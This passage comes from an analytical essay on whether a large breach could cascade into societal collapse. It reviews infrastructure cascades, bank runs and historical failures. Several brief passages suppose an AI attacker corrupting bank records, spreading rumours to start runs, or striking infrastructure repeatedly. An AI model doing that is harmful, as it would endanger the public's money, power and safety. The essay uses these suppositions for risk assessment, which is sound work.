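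British figures from the same source look similar. Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles (2009), in *Infrastructure interdependency analysis*, report that 19 of 125 incidents (about 15 per cent) reached another infrastructure. In the statistical model they fitted to the data, the frequency of cascades fell almost exponentially with the number of infrastructures involved. This tail is much thinner than the one for blackout sizes in the last section. But 19 cascades are too few to establish the shape of a tail, and Bloomfield and colleagues expected costs to rise faster than the number of infrastructures hit.

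Operators may be one reason why cascades stop. *Systems that Should Have Failed* (de Bruijne and van Eeten) draws on more than 130 interviews and long observation of control rooms in power, water and telecommunications. Service stayed surprisingly reliable after privatisation split these systems among competing companies, although the leading theories of accidents, including Perrow's, predicted that reliability would get worse. During California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, the grid operator cut customers off for a total of 27 hours on eight days. The lost power equalled about an hour's supply for the state's homes.

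Staff did this by improvising. They set aside procedures that no longer fitted, relied on experience and made informal deals by telephone with people at other companies. An attacker could disrupt such improvising by jamming telephones or feeding control rooms false readings, as the hackers who struck Ukraine in 2015 partly did.

### How far to trust the record

Journalists are more likely to cover a failure that spreads, so news reports make cascades look more common than they are. The reports also make cascades look shallower, because journalists are less likely to trace the third or fourth consequence of a power cut. Reporters would also struggle to spot two sectors weakening each other, which requires inside knowledge of both.

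Bloomfield and colleagues describe such a loop in parts of Hull during the 2007 floods, where water cut off the electricity, the electric pumps stopped, and the water rose further. They also found that utility managers, despite knowing the subject well, had been surprised by dependencies in their own systems.

One such surprise came in Rome in January 2004, when a cooling pipe burst and flooded a telephone exchange. According to Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, the airport closed its check-in desks, banks and post offices had delays, and the city's power company could no longer monitor part of the grid. The company had paid for two separate communication links to prevent this, but maintenance work had temporarily routed both through the flooded exchange. For 83 minutes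 its staff could neither monitor nor control the affected substations, and by luck none of them needed attention. In a database this is a one-step cascade that did little harm, but the same fault could have caused a blackout on a stormy night.

A few years of European news also contain few extreme events, so the Dutch data are good evidence about ordinary faults but much weaker evidence about a week-long national blackout, after batteries and fuel have run out. *Empirical Framework for Characterizing Infrastructure Failure Interdependencies* (2007) instead began with disasters: the North American blackout of 2003, the Quebec ice storm of 1998 and three Florida hurricanes in 2004. This method shows what a major power cut does to other sectors, but not how often small failures grow into large ones.

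A catastrophe would not need a long chain of failures. Stergiopoulos and colleagues note that failures rarely reach infrastructure four or five steps away, but water, telephones, hospitals, petrol stations and payments all depend directly on electricity. A long enough power failure across a whole country would put every sector in trouble after a single step. The reassuring figures in the table come mostly from local failures, where neighbouring towns could still send help.

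An attacker could also disrupt several sectors at once, without a cascade. Klaver and Luiijf point out in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures* that a flaw in shared software can cause this kind of common-mode failure. A breach that exploited such a flaw could reach water and telephone companies directly, without a power cut. The record of how accidents spread is little help in estimating how likely that is. For the third link, then, the history of cascades is reassuring about a breach that stops one service in one region, but hardly reassuring about one that has already blacked out a country.

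### When people spread the failure

Failure can spread through people's beliefs as well as through wires and pipes. When it spreads through beliefs, a small fault may do far more damage than its physical size would suggest.

In May 2021 criminals locked some of the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Allianz Commercial reports panic buying and fuel shortages. Petrol stations ran dry even in parts of Florida, which gets most of its fuel by ship. Panic buying can empty stations even if deliveries continue as usual. Suppose drivers use a tenth of a tank a day and their tanks are half full on average. If everybody fills up on the same day, they buy half a tank each, which is five times the normal amount.

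An attack need not be real to alarm the public. Earlier that year, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had tried to poison the town's water by raising the level of lye, and that a worker had reversed the change at once. AlphaGalileo's *Cyberattacks can trigger societal crises, scientists warn* describes a study of social media posts from the following week. The study treats the public's reaction as an important part of the crisis. The FBI later could not confirm that anybody had hacked the plant, and a former city manager blamed an employee's mistake.

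The sociologist Duncan Watts modelled this kind of spread in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). Each person in the model acts once a certain share of their neighbours have acted. If that share is a fifth, a person with five contacts panics as soon as one of them does, while a person with twenty waits for four. Most small shocks die out among people who are hard to sway, but occasionally one reaches a large connected group of easily swayed people and spreads to nearly everyone. A single node can therefore start a collapse in this model, which it could not do in a healthy pair of Buldyrev's networks. These cascades are rare, and they are hard to predict because the shock that starts one looks like the many that died out.

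Banks are especially exposed because panic is a sensible response to other people's panic. Diamond and Dybvig explained why in a famous paper of 1983. Take a bank that owes depositors $100. It holds $10 in cash and has lent out $90, and if it had to sell those loans in a hurry it would get only 80 cents on the dollar. It can then raise

10 + 0.8 × 90 = $82

If everyone asks for their money, the last $18 of claims go unpaid, so anyone who expects a run has a reason to withdraw first. The bank may have been sound until people began to doubt it.

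Telephones and the internet have made bank runs much faster. Customers withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual over ten days in September 2008. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning. Neither run required a utility's equipment to fail, and repair crews could not have helped.

### Lehman Brothers, September 2008

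The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with debts of $613 billion. The trouble spread within a day, mainly because nobody knew who would lose money next.

| Date in 2008 | What failed | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | A large money market fund could no longer repay investors in full, and the insurer AIG ran short of cash | The Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion |
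| 19 September | Investors had withdrawn about $300 billion from similar funds in a week | The US Treasury guaranteed money market funds |
| 25 September | Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in US history | Regulators sold it to JPMorgan Chase, and depositors lost nothing |
| 30 September | Irish banks could no longer borrow | Ireland guaranteed bank debts worth more than twice its annual output |
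| 3 October | Confidence in US banks was still falling | Congress approved $700 billion for rescues and raised the limit on deposit insurance |

Investors' panic over money market funds was far out of proportion to the losses. Savers treated these funds as if they were bank accounts. The Reserve Primary Fund had put only a little over 1 per cent of its money into Lehman's debt, but investors asked to withdraw about $40 billion, well over half of the fund, in two days. They then pulled money out of other funds that had lent Lehman nothing. Companies relied on short-term loans from these funds to pay wages and suppliers, so the run threatened ordinary businesses within the week.

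On 7 October 2008, the chairman of Royal Bank of Scotland told Britain's finance minister, Alistair Darling, that the bank could last only a few more hours. The Bank of England secretly lent the bank money, and the next day the government announced a rescue of the banking system.

These measures worked because the underlying problem was a loss of confidence. The guarantee on money market funds covered about $3 trillion and never paid out, since investors who trusted it had no reason to withdraw. A central bank can also create money in minutes, but it cannot create transformers or clean water. That difference explains much of why the financial system nearly collapsed while society did not. Power stations, farms and lorries were in the same condition on 16 September as on the 14th. The recession that followed was severe, with US unemployment reaching 10 per cent, but people could still buy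 food and call the police.

In October 2008, Iceland's three big banks, which made up most of its banking system, all failed within a week. They were far too large for the state to save, so Iceland is a partial test of how a society copes when its banks are not rescued. The government moved Icelanders' deposits into new state-owned banks and left most foreign lenders to take the losses. The economy shrank by roughly a tenth over two years, and the government fell after protests, leading to an early election. But domestic card payments kept working, public order held, and people could still get necessities. Iceland was small, rich and able to call on foreign loans, so a simultaneous failure everywhere could be much worse.

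### Could corrupted records start a run?

During the bank rescues of 2008, everybody knew how much money each customer had, and the only doubt was whether the bank could pay. A breach could remove that advantage if the intruder altered the records. A promise to protect every deposit would then be hard to keep until somebody established what the deposits were, and lending the bank more money would not help with that.

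False information can start a bank run. In June 2014 anonymous messages in Bulgaria warned that First Investment Bank, one of the country's largest, was about to fail. Another bank had collapsed a week earlier, so people were ready to believe the messages, and customers withdrew about €400 million within hours. The government arranged a credit line several times as large as the withdrawals, and the bank survived.

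Faulty records have so far caused less panic than one might expect. When the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system in April 2018, up to 1.9 million customers could not use their accounts properly, and some saw other people's balances. The problems lasted for months, and about 80,000 of TSB's roughly five million customers left that year. But nobody thought the money had gone, and TSB had plainly caused the problem itself. An intruder who altered balances at several banks and said so publicly would frighten people much more.

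Banks also depend on one another's payments, so a stoppage can spread even if the public stays calm. In 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver the government bonds it had sold, and it had to borrow more than $20 billion from the Federal Reserve overnight. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) simulates an attack that stops one of the five most active American banks from sending payments for a day. On average, the effects spread to 38 per cent of the network. The Federal Reserve could lend to the affected banks, but only if its own systems still worked and it could tell which payments were genuine.

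Restoring the records would be the hard part. Each transfer leaves traces at the sending bank, the receiving bank and the payment system between them, and many American banks store a protected copy of customers' accounts every night. If an intruder made obvious changes on one day, the banks would probably have to restore the previous night's copy and work through a day's disputed payments. Slow, subtle changes over several months would be worse, because the copies would contain them too. But hiding changes for that long would be harder, since millions of customers check their balances.

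Governments can gain time by closing the banks. The United States shut every bank for a week in March 1933, inspected them, and reopened the sound ones, and depositors brought much of their cash back. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970. People paid one another with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers and judged whose cheques to accept. This would be harder in a modern city, where most people carry little cash and buy from strangers. But the food would still be there, so governments could ration it or let shops sell on credit while engineers rebuilt the accounts.

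A breach that corrupted payment records could therefore plausibly start a bank run, most likely if it hit several banks at once when people already distrusted them. An attacker using AI could alter the records and flood the public with convincing rumours about them at the same time. The damage could reach the $100 billion tier. To threaten people's survival as well, the attacker would have to cut off food, water or power for longer than stocks last, which a bank run does not do by itself.

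## What happens to a society when the power stays off

A long power cut eventually threatens supplies of food and water. How soon this happens depends on reserves such as batteries, diesel and stored food, which keep essential services going while engineers repair the grid. The fourth link in the chain is an outage that outlasts these reserves, and the fifth is a breakdown of order that continues after supplies return.

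### The race between reserves and repair

A reserve lasts longer if somebody keeps topping it up. Suppose a hospital has enough diesel for *S* days, and deliveries replace a share *r* of what it burns each day. The diesel then lasts

S / (1 − r) days

A hospital with three days' fuel and no deliveries can run for three days. If deliveries replace half of the fuel it burns, it can run for six days, and if they replace nine-tenths, it can run for thirty. Deliveries that fall well short of normal supply can therefore keep it running for weeks instead of days.

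Mobile telephones are among the first services to fail. In Britain only about a fifth of mast sites have backup power for an hour or more, and 5 per cent have it for six hours, according to *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a report by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Roughly 90 per cent of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, so mobile operators have had little reason to prepare for longer ones. Ofcom estimates that keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone for four hours would cost about £1 billion. Norway requires two hours of backup, or four in rural areas, and Switzerland has considered requiring up to 72. Ofcom published its expectations for backup power at masts in 2026 guidance (ISPreview, 2026).

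Hospitals last longer. FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), the US emergency agency's plan for long blackouts, gives American hospitals with emergency departments only a few days of generator power. It also expects the failure rate of backup generators to reach about 15 per cent after 24 hours of continuous use. A hospital with two generators would lose both with a probability of

0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2 per cent

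if they failed independently. But diesel stored for more than a year forms sediment, and two generators that share an old tank may clog together. Dialysis centres generally have no generator at all.

Water supplies depend on electric pumps, so pressure falls within hours except where the water runs downhill. Petrol stations also need electricity to pump fuel out of their tanks. Germany keeps large national fuel stocks, mostly in above-ground tanks that can fill lorries by gravity, but somebody still has to find the lorries, clear the roads and tell the drivers where to go.

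The timeline below draws mainly on a German study from 2011, described in the next part, with British and American figures where they exist.

| Time without power | What stops or runs short |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Electric trains, traffic lights, cash machines, petrol pumps and most home telephones |
| 2 to 8 hours | Most mobile masts, the emergency services' radio network and water on high ground |
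| 1 day | Chilled food and medicines, and generator fuel on livestock farms |
| 2 to 4 days | Hospital generators without new fuel, refrigerated food warehouses, shop shelves and many bank branches |
| 1 week | Insulin, blood products, dialysis fluid and clean clothes |
| 2 weeks | Nearly everything that does not come from outside the area |

The order in which services fail matters as much as how soon they fail. Telephones fail first, and people need them to organise deliveries of everything else. UKERC, a British energy research centre, warns of possible "tipping points" when a sector such as telecommunications runs out of backup power, after which the harm could grow much faster than the length of the outage.

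### The German case for collapse

The German parliament asked its technology assessment office what would happen if a blackout covered several federal states for at least two weeks. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2011) answered in *What happens during a blackout* that it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole".

Their strongest argument is that a long blackout would also disrupt the rescue effort. Germany has a capable disaster service, legal powers to requisition transport, a grain reserve and 5,200 emergency wells. Using these requires coordination by telephone and radio, which would depend on diesel generators, and delivering the diesel would itself require coordination. Base stations in the new police and fire radio network had two hours of battery power, compared with four to eight in the old one. Even with plenty of fuel in the country, crisis staff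 would soon be unable to tell which hospital was about to run out.

The failures also make one another worse. Patients from nursing homes and dialysis centres overwhelm the few hospitals that still have power. People cook and light their homes with open flames while firefighters lack water. Petermann and colleagues expect that, by the end of the first week at the latest, very large numbers of people will die or fall ill unless medical supplies and staff arrive from outside.

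The team argued carefully but did not measure the consequences. They commissioned reports from consultants, interviewed specialists (some of whom refused to answer) and traced plausible consequences sector by sector. They did not estimate how many people would die. They concluded that the result would be a "national disaster" that the authorities could mitigate but not control, which is milder than their opening. Their scenario also lasts only two weeks, so it cannot show a loss lasting years, which societal collapse requires.

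Germany had already had a smaller blackout in November 2005, when heavy snow cut off power to about 250,000 people in the Münsterland region, some for as long as seven days. Of 592 residents surveyed afterwards, 88 per cent had been unable to use a landline and 73 per cent a mobile phone. The telephones failed much as the study predicts, but the later steps it describes did not follow because the surrounding country had power and could send generators.

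### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

A much more extreme claim is that nine in ten Americans would be dead after a year without electricity. It comes from a congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse (House Committee on Armed Services, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above a country, and it can damage electronics over a huge area.

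At the hearing, in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then unpublished novel he had read. In it, 90 per cent of Americans are dead a year after such an attack, and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired the official commission on the subject, replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, but reasoned that a basically rural economy could probably support only about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

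People then repeated the number without mentioning the novel. Pry (2014) told Congress that a pulse attack or a severe solar storm could kill "9 of 10 Americans", and Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic pulse catastrophe* describes a newspaper article that quoted this testimony as an authority. According to Power Magazine, the former CIA director James Woolsey cited two estimates to a Senate committee, one that two-thirds would die and another that 90 per cent would. Lowell Wood, another member of Graham's commission, gave a vaguer version of the commission's estimate, which The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes as tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more".

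Graham's comparison is weak support for so precise a figure. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but hunger was not what kept the number down. The country was exporting food and its population was growing fast. Wood compared life after an attack with the 1880s, and the population in 1880 was about 50 million. The same reasoning would then give

1 − 50 / 300 ≈ 83 per cent dead

so the answer depends on which past decade one picks. The comparison could also err in the other direction, because Americans in 1860 had horses, wells and hand tools, and knew how to use them.

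At the hearing, Graham agreed that an average city holds about three days' food. But American farms harvest more than 400 million tonnes of grain in a typical year, most of which goes to animals, fuel and export. A person living on grain alone needs roughly 230 kilograms a year, so 340 million people would need about 78 million tonnes, less than a fifth of the harvest. Starvation on the scale of the novel would therefore occur only if people could not move and mill grain for months and then did not plant the next crop. That could happen if diesel and all organised government disappeared for a year, which is the assumption behind the 90 per cent figure.

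It also assumes that the attack destroys equipment everywhere at once. Graham contrasted this with the blackout of August 2003, when protective devices saved the equipment and power returned within two days. He named a widespread, well-coordinated cyberattack as a comparable threat, but hackers would have to destroy hundreds of transformers to cause that much damage, and none is publicly known to have destroyed even one large transformer.

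### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut off electricity to the whole island. Over the 102 days to the end of the year, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without a mobile signal, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Chan School study estimates significant death toll in Puerto Rico*. On 29 May 2018, more than eight months after the storm, 13,000 customers were still waiting for power, as Greentech Media's *Hurricane-Linked Deaths Top 4,600 in Puerto Rico* reports. With about 3.3 million inhabitants, the island had accumulated

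3.3 million × 84 ≈ 277 million person-days

by the end of 2017, or 40 per cent of GovAI's threshold for a $100 billion attack. It is one of the closest real cases to the outage in the German scenario, and it lasted much longer.

Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* explains that the island had not adopted the official US procedure for recording deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. A patient who died because an oxygen machine had no power could easily be recorded as an ordinary death from lung disease. Researchers therefore estimated *excess deaths*, the number above what would normally occur.

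The New York Times compared Puerto Rico's death records with those of earlier years and found 1,052 extra deaths in 42 days, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hurricane Maria death toll in Puerto Rico could exceed 4,000*. George Washington University researchers, working for the Puerto Rican government, covered a longer period and allowed for the many people who had left. For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and colleagues visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died, instead of using the island's records for the period after the storm.

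| Estimate | Excess deaths | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official count | 64 (not an excess estimate) | Autumn 2017 | Deaths that officials attributed to the storm |
| New York Times | 1,052 | 42 days | Death records against earlier years |
| George Washington University | 2,975 | September 2017 to February 2018 | Death records against a forecast adjusted for migration |
| Kishore and colleagues | 4,645 (range 793 to 8,498) | To 31 December 2017 | Household survey against the 2016 death rate |
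| Later review of the estimates | 3,000 to 3,500 | September 2017 to early spring 2018 | Comparison of methods, allowing for migration |

The survey's range is so wide because it rests on only 38 reported deaths. That was 62 per cent above the 2016 rate, which would have produced about 23.5 deaths in the same households, so the excess was 14.5. A count of 38 can easily vary by chance by

1.96 × √38 ≈ 12

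in either direction. The true excess in the sample could then be anything from about 2.5 to 26.5 deaths, and scaling this up to the whole island reproduces the published range almost exactly. Kishore and colleagues thought their central figure was probably too low, since nobody can report a death in a household where no one survived. But a figure near 3,000 is more reliable, because it comes from records of every registered death.

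The survey is more useful for explaining why people died. Residents attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care, and the death rate was still high in December. During a long outage, people evidently keep dying from missed treatment well after the initial disaster.

Some 3,000 deaths are about 0.09 per cent of Puerto Rico's population. The novel's 90 per cent is a thousand times as high, and even the top of the survey's range is 0.26 per cent. The count covers less than a year, and the storm's floods and landslides caused some of the deaths. The government continued to function, though large numbers of people moved to the mainland. The comparison's great weakness is that the mainland still had power. FEMA flew in food and water in its longest such air mission.

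### Ukraine under bombardment

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply dates back to 2014 and includes the hacks that cut the power in 2015 and 2016. It intensified in October 2022, with hundreds of missile and drone attacks on power stations, substations and transformers. Between early 2022 and April 2023 the country's available generating capacity fell by 51 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The average household went a total of five weeks without power between 10 October and the end of December 2022. That is 35 days out of 83, which left an average of

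24 × (83 − 35) / 83 ≈ 14 hours of electricity a day

About 30 million people live in Ukraine's government-held territory, so five weeks without power for each of them comes to roughly a billion person-days. That exceeds GovAI's threshold of 700 million, yet Ukraine has not collapsed, even during an invasion.

The harm was limited largely because operators rationed power through rolling cuts, so people could charge telephones, fill water tanks and run a refrigerator for part of each day. In the formula above, these hours of supply replenished everyone's reserves. An unbroken five-week outage would produce the same number of person-days but far more harm.

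Preparation helped too. Ukraine had stockpiled spare equipment and modelled attacks before the invasion. Engineers who could no longer trust their screens worked switches by hand and used Starlink satellite terminals when other communications failed. Foreign governments sent equipment and advice. It also helped that demand had dropped by about 40 per cent soon after the invasion, because factories closed and millions of people fled.

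Later attacks were heavier. Ukraine lost another 9 gigawatts of capacity in the spring of 2024, about half of the previous winter's peak demand. In January 2026, strikes left roughly half of Kyiv's apartment buildings without heating during a hard frost, and the mayor urged residents who could leave the city to do so. The state kept governing and fighting. Up to early 2024, cyberattacks had caused only limited, brief interruptions, while missiles had brought the grid close to collapse. To collapse a society, a breach would have to do more damage than one of the world's most experienced hacking groups managed in Ukraine with military support.

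### Does order break down in the dark?

New York City has had three major blackouts. In November 1965 people spent a calm night by candlelight. On 13 July 1977 lightning struck power lines north of the city, and power took 25 hours to return fully. In that time looters attacked more than 1,600 shops, arsonists and accidents started over 1,000 fires, and police arrested more than 3,700 people. In August 2003 the power was out for up to 29 hours, and police made about 850 arrests, slightly fewer than on an ordinary summer day.

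The loss of power was similar each time, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. In 1977 the city was emerging from near-bankruptcy and had laid off thousands of police officers, unemployment was high in the districts that suffered most, and a heatwave had brought people onto the streets. The power failed after nine in the evening, when shopkeepers had gone home. In 2003 it failed shortly after four in the afternoon, and many owners could stay and guard their shops. The blackout is better described as a trigger of the 1977 riots than as their cause. The riots ended within about a day, and New York recovered.

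Although New York City stayed calm during the 2003 blackout, the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual died there, mostly from disease rather than accidents. As in Puerto Rico, the official count had been far lower.

Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in Ohio in 1963, sent teams to hundreds of disaster sites. They found that panic was rare. Most people who escaped danger first helped relatives and neighbours, and survivors had usually done much of the rescue work before professionals arrived. Looting was uncommon after natural disasters, but rumours of it were common. Such rumours can do harm. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, officials in New Orleans moved police from rescue work to stopping looters, partly because of reports that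 turned out to be false or exaggerated.

Quarantelli also documented an exception on the Caribbean island of St Croix, where Hurricane Hugo damaged most of the buildings in 1989 and cut the island off from the outside world. People from every social class looted shops, and some police officers joined in. Order returned after the United States sent more than 1,000 troops. St Croix had several features of the collapse scenario at once: near-total damage, isolation, fear of running out of food and local authorities who could not cope.

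The findings on cooperation are therefore sound for the first days of a disaster in which people expect help, but less reliable for the third week of a blackout. Petermann and colleagues reviewed this research and called many assumptions about panicking or antisocial crowds dubious, but they also found little work on how stress builds up during a prolonged threat.

### The search for one decisive target

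Long before computers, military planners hoped to find a single point of failure in an economy, a part whose loss would stop the rest. In the 1930s instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama developed what became known as the *industrial web* theory. They held that a modern economy was so interconnected that bombing a few vital points would paralyse it and end its people's will to fight. One of their favourite examples was a flood in Pittsburgh that stopped the only factory making a particular spring, which halted the production of many aircraft propellers.

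American bombers tested the theory at Schweinfurt, a German town whose factories made roughly half of the country's ball bearings, which almost every weapon and vehicle needed. On 17 August 1943, the Americans sent 230 bombers and lost 36. On 14 October, they sent 291 and lost 60. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later said that the raids had cut production of bearings by 38 per cent and then by 67 per cent.

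But weapons continued to reach the front. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official investigation after the war, found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production. The planners were right that everyone needed bearings, but they underestimated manufacturers' stocks and did not foresee how people would adapt. Engineers redesigned equipment to use fewer or simpler bearings, Sweden and Switzerland sold Germany more, and managers moved the machines to other towns.

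Supporters of the theory can point out that the Americans lost so many aircraft over Schweinfurt that they did not return in force for four months, and that Speer thought continued attacks would have been disastrous. The survey also concluded that Germany's electricity system had been vulnerable and that the Allies had been wrong to neglect it. Sustained attacks on fuel plants and railways in 1944 and 1945 did eventually cripple the German economy, though they took thousands of flights and the regime lasted until foreign armies overran it. An AI attacker would not lose crews and could strike again the next day, so defenders could not count on a pause like the one after Schweinfurt. But like the planners of 1943, the attacker would have limited information about the victim's stocks and substitutes.

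American-led forces attacked Iraq's power stations from the first night of the war in January 1991, and by the end of the fighting six weeks later electricity output had fallen to about 4 per cent of its pre-war level. A United Nations mission that visited in March wrote that the bombing had returned Iraq to a "pre-industrial age". Without electricity, cities could not purify water or pump away sewage, and cholera and typhoid spread in the following months.

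Most of the deaths from the loss of power came after the bombing had stopped. In 1992 a team led by the epidemiologist Alberto Ascherio used a household survey to estimate that about 46,900 more children than usual died between January and August 1991. That is about 0.26 per cent of Iraq's population of some 18 million, roughly three times the share that died in Puerto Rico. The estimate is uncertain and does not separate the effects of the blackout from those of war, international sanctions and the revolts that broke out in March.

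Those revolts spread to 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces, and for a few weeks the state looked close to falling. The government then crushed the revolt in the south, lost control of much of the Kurdish north, and stayed in power for another 12 years. Iraqi engineers restored much of the power supply within a year by stripping parts from wrecked stations. Losing nearly all of the national grid in a mostly urban country, while sanctions severely limited help from abroad, led to a humanitarian disaster but did not bring down the government. Of all these cases, Iraq is the strongest evidence that a society can survive a long blackout, and it also best shows how many people can die even when the society survives.

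### No case without help

Even Iraq received some relief, imported food and traded across its border with Jordan, and the other places had much more support. In 2017 there were about a hundred other Americans to help each Puerto Rican. If 100 million Americans lost power, there would be fewer than two and a half others to help each of them, and those others would also be trying to keep their own region running.

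Under FEMA's plan, if power will return within two weeks, the agency intends to keep essential services going where people are. If the outage will last longer, it expects many people to move to places that have electricity, and it would help those who cannot leave by themselves. If the entire continent lost power, people would have nowhere nearby to go.

No such blackout has ever happened, so nobody has observed how survivors behave in one. Ships could bring supplies from other continents, but the crossing takes a week or more, and Petermann and colleagues point out that port cranes and conveyor belts need electricity. Until those supplies arrived, *r* in the formula would be close to zero for everyone, and a hospital with three days of diesel could run its generators for little more than three days.

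## Whether one breakdown has ever ended a society

No modern country has collapsed because of a power failure, but historians have blamed the end of several older societies on a single failure. The examples are the loss of Angkor's canals, Marib's dam, the Inca emperor and Ireland's potato crop. These are the best historical candidates for the strong claim that one breakdown can end a working society. Whether they support it depends largely on whether each society was still working when the breakdown came.

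### Angkor's canals

Angkor, in what is now Cambodia, was the largest city in the world before the industrial age. Its canals, embankments and reservoirs stored monsoon rain for the dry season and carried floodwater away. In 2018 the geographer Dan Penny, the complexity scientist Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues argued that a series of floods had destroyed this network. They wrote in The Conversation that the damage set off a cascade that "ultimately toppled the entire city".

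The team turned archaeological maps of Angkor's waterways into a computer model and ran floods through it. Discover's *How Climatic Changes Toppled The Ancient Megacity Of Angkor* explains that erosion and sediment made the damage self-reinforcing. A channel that carries more water than its neighbour erodes wider and takes even more in the next flood, while the neighbour silts up. Suppose, for illustration, that one of two channels at a fork carries 55 per cent of the water, and that each flood leaves the channels with capacities in proportion to the squares of their flows. Over four floods, the larger channel's share rises to 60, 69, 83 and then 96 per cent, and fields on the other channel go dry.

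Rainfall in the region swung between long droughts and very wet years in the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries, so the floods in the model are realistic. Penny told the University of Sydney (2018) that the network's weakness gave "a mechanistic explanation" for the city's end. But a model of the canals cannot show whether the city was still thriving when they failed.

Four months later, new evidence suggested that it was not. For *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline* (2019), Penny, Hall and colleagues drilled into the mud of the moat around Angkor Thom, the walled centre of the city. They measured pollen, charcoal and washed-in soil, which indicate how much people were clearing, burning and building nearby. This activity fell steadily from about 1316. Swamp plants spread across the moat from about 1374, and by the end of the century nobody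 was maintaining it. Thai forces, whom older histories blame for the city's fall, did not occupy Angkor until 1431.

Penny and colleagues therefore suggest that the canals may have failed because the elite had already left, perhaps for places with better access to sea trade. The evidence comes mainly from one core of mud 70 centimetres long, and three of its radiocarbon dates did not fit the sequence. The evidence is also better for the administrative centre than for the farms around it. Even so, the failure of the canals now looks more like the last stage of a long decline than a sudden blow to a healthy city.

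Ordinary people may have stayed after the elite left. *Re-evaluating the occupation history of Koh Ker, Cambodia, during the Angkor period* (Hall, Penny and Hamilton, 2018) examines a nearby city that was briefly the royal capital in the tenth century. People kept living and farming there for several centuries after the court left.

### The dam at Marib

The Great Dam of Marib, in Yemen, was about 650 metres long and could water about 10,000 hectares of farmland, according to National Geographic (2015). Nothing else could supply an oasis of that size, so the dam was a single point of failure. It broke for the last time sometime between the mid-sixth century and 632. The Koran describes a flood that left bitter fruit and tamarisk where there had been gardens, and Arab tradition holds that whole tribes moved away.

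But the dam had broken several times before, and people had rebuilt it. One inscription records a repair that took 20,000 men and more than 14,000 camels. Another, from 548, lists 50,806 measures of flour and 3,000 cattle among the supplies. Only a government that could gather food and labour on this scale could maintain the oasis.

By the time of the last breach, southern Arabia no longer had such a government. The Sabaean kingdom, which had depended on the dam for centuries, had fallen to its neighbour Himyar in the third century. The Ethiopian kingdom of Aksum conquered Himyar in 525, a plague followed in the 540s, and Persia took control around 570.

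Most accounts of Himyar's decline emphasize war and foreign interference, but the climate scientist Dominik Fleitmann points to an extreme drought that lasted several years. University of Basel's *Droughts in the sixth century paved the way for Islam* explains that the first climate record could not show whether the drought came before or after the decline. Fleitmann narrowed the date using historical documents and evidence of Dead Sea water levels.

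Whichever account is right, the final breach ended an oasis long after the kingdom that had relied on it was gone. The dam had failed repeatedly before, and the failure became permanent only when nobody could organise the repair.

### An emperor held hostage

On 16 November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 Spaniards, seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Cajamarca. The empire had perhaps 10 million people, and its armies vastly outnumbered the invaders. But Atahualpa's generals did not attack while the Spaniards held him. He continued to issue orders from captivity and had a room filled with gold as ransom. The Spaniards killed him the following July and entered the capital, Cuzco, in November 1533.

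This is the famous case that most resembles a breach, because a tiny force took control of the centre of a large system and used the system's own chain of command against it. The capital fell one year after the capture.

But the empire was already in trouble. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters at first welcomed the Spaniards. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, gave Pizarro food, porters and thousands of soldiers. An epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor in the 1520s, which started the dispute over the throne, though historians disagree about whether it was smallpox from Europe. They also disagree about how much credit the Spaniards deserve for the conquest, since older accounts barely mention their allies.

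Inca resistance continued for decades too. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged them in Cuzco in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Epidemics and forced labour under Spanish rule caused the worst loss of life. The historian Noble David Cook estimated that Peru's native population fell from about 9 million in 1520 to about 600,000 a century later.

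Other states have lost their rulers in the same way and survived. In 1449 Mongols captured the emperor of Ming China and expected to use him in bargaining. Officials in Beijing put the emperor's brother on the throne, which made the hostage nearly worthless, and they held the city. The Aztecs chose a new ruler in 1520 after the Spaniards had taken Moctezuma, and drove the Spaniards out of the capital, though they returned the next year with a large army of native allies. A captured ruler is a single point of failure only if nobody can take over, and in Peru the civil war had left nobody whom both sides would accept.

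### The potato blight

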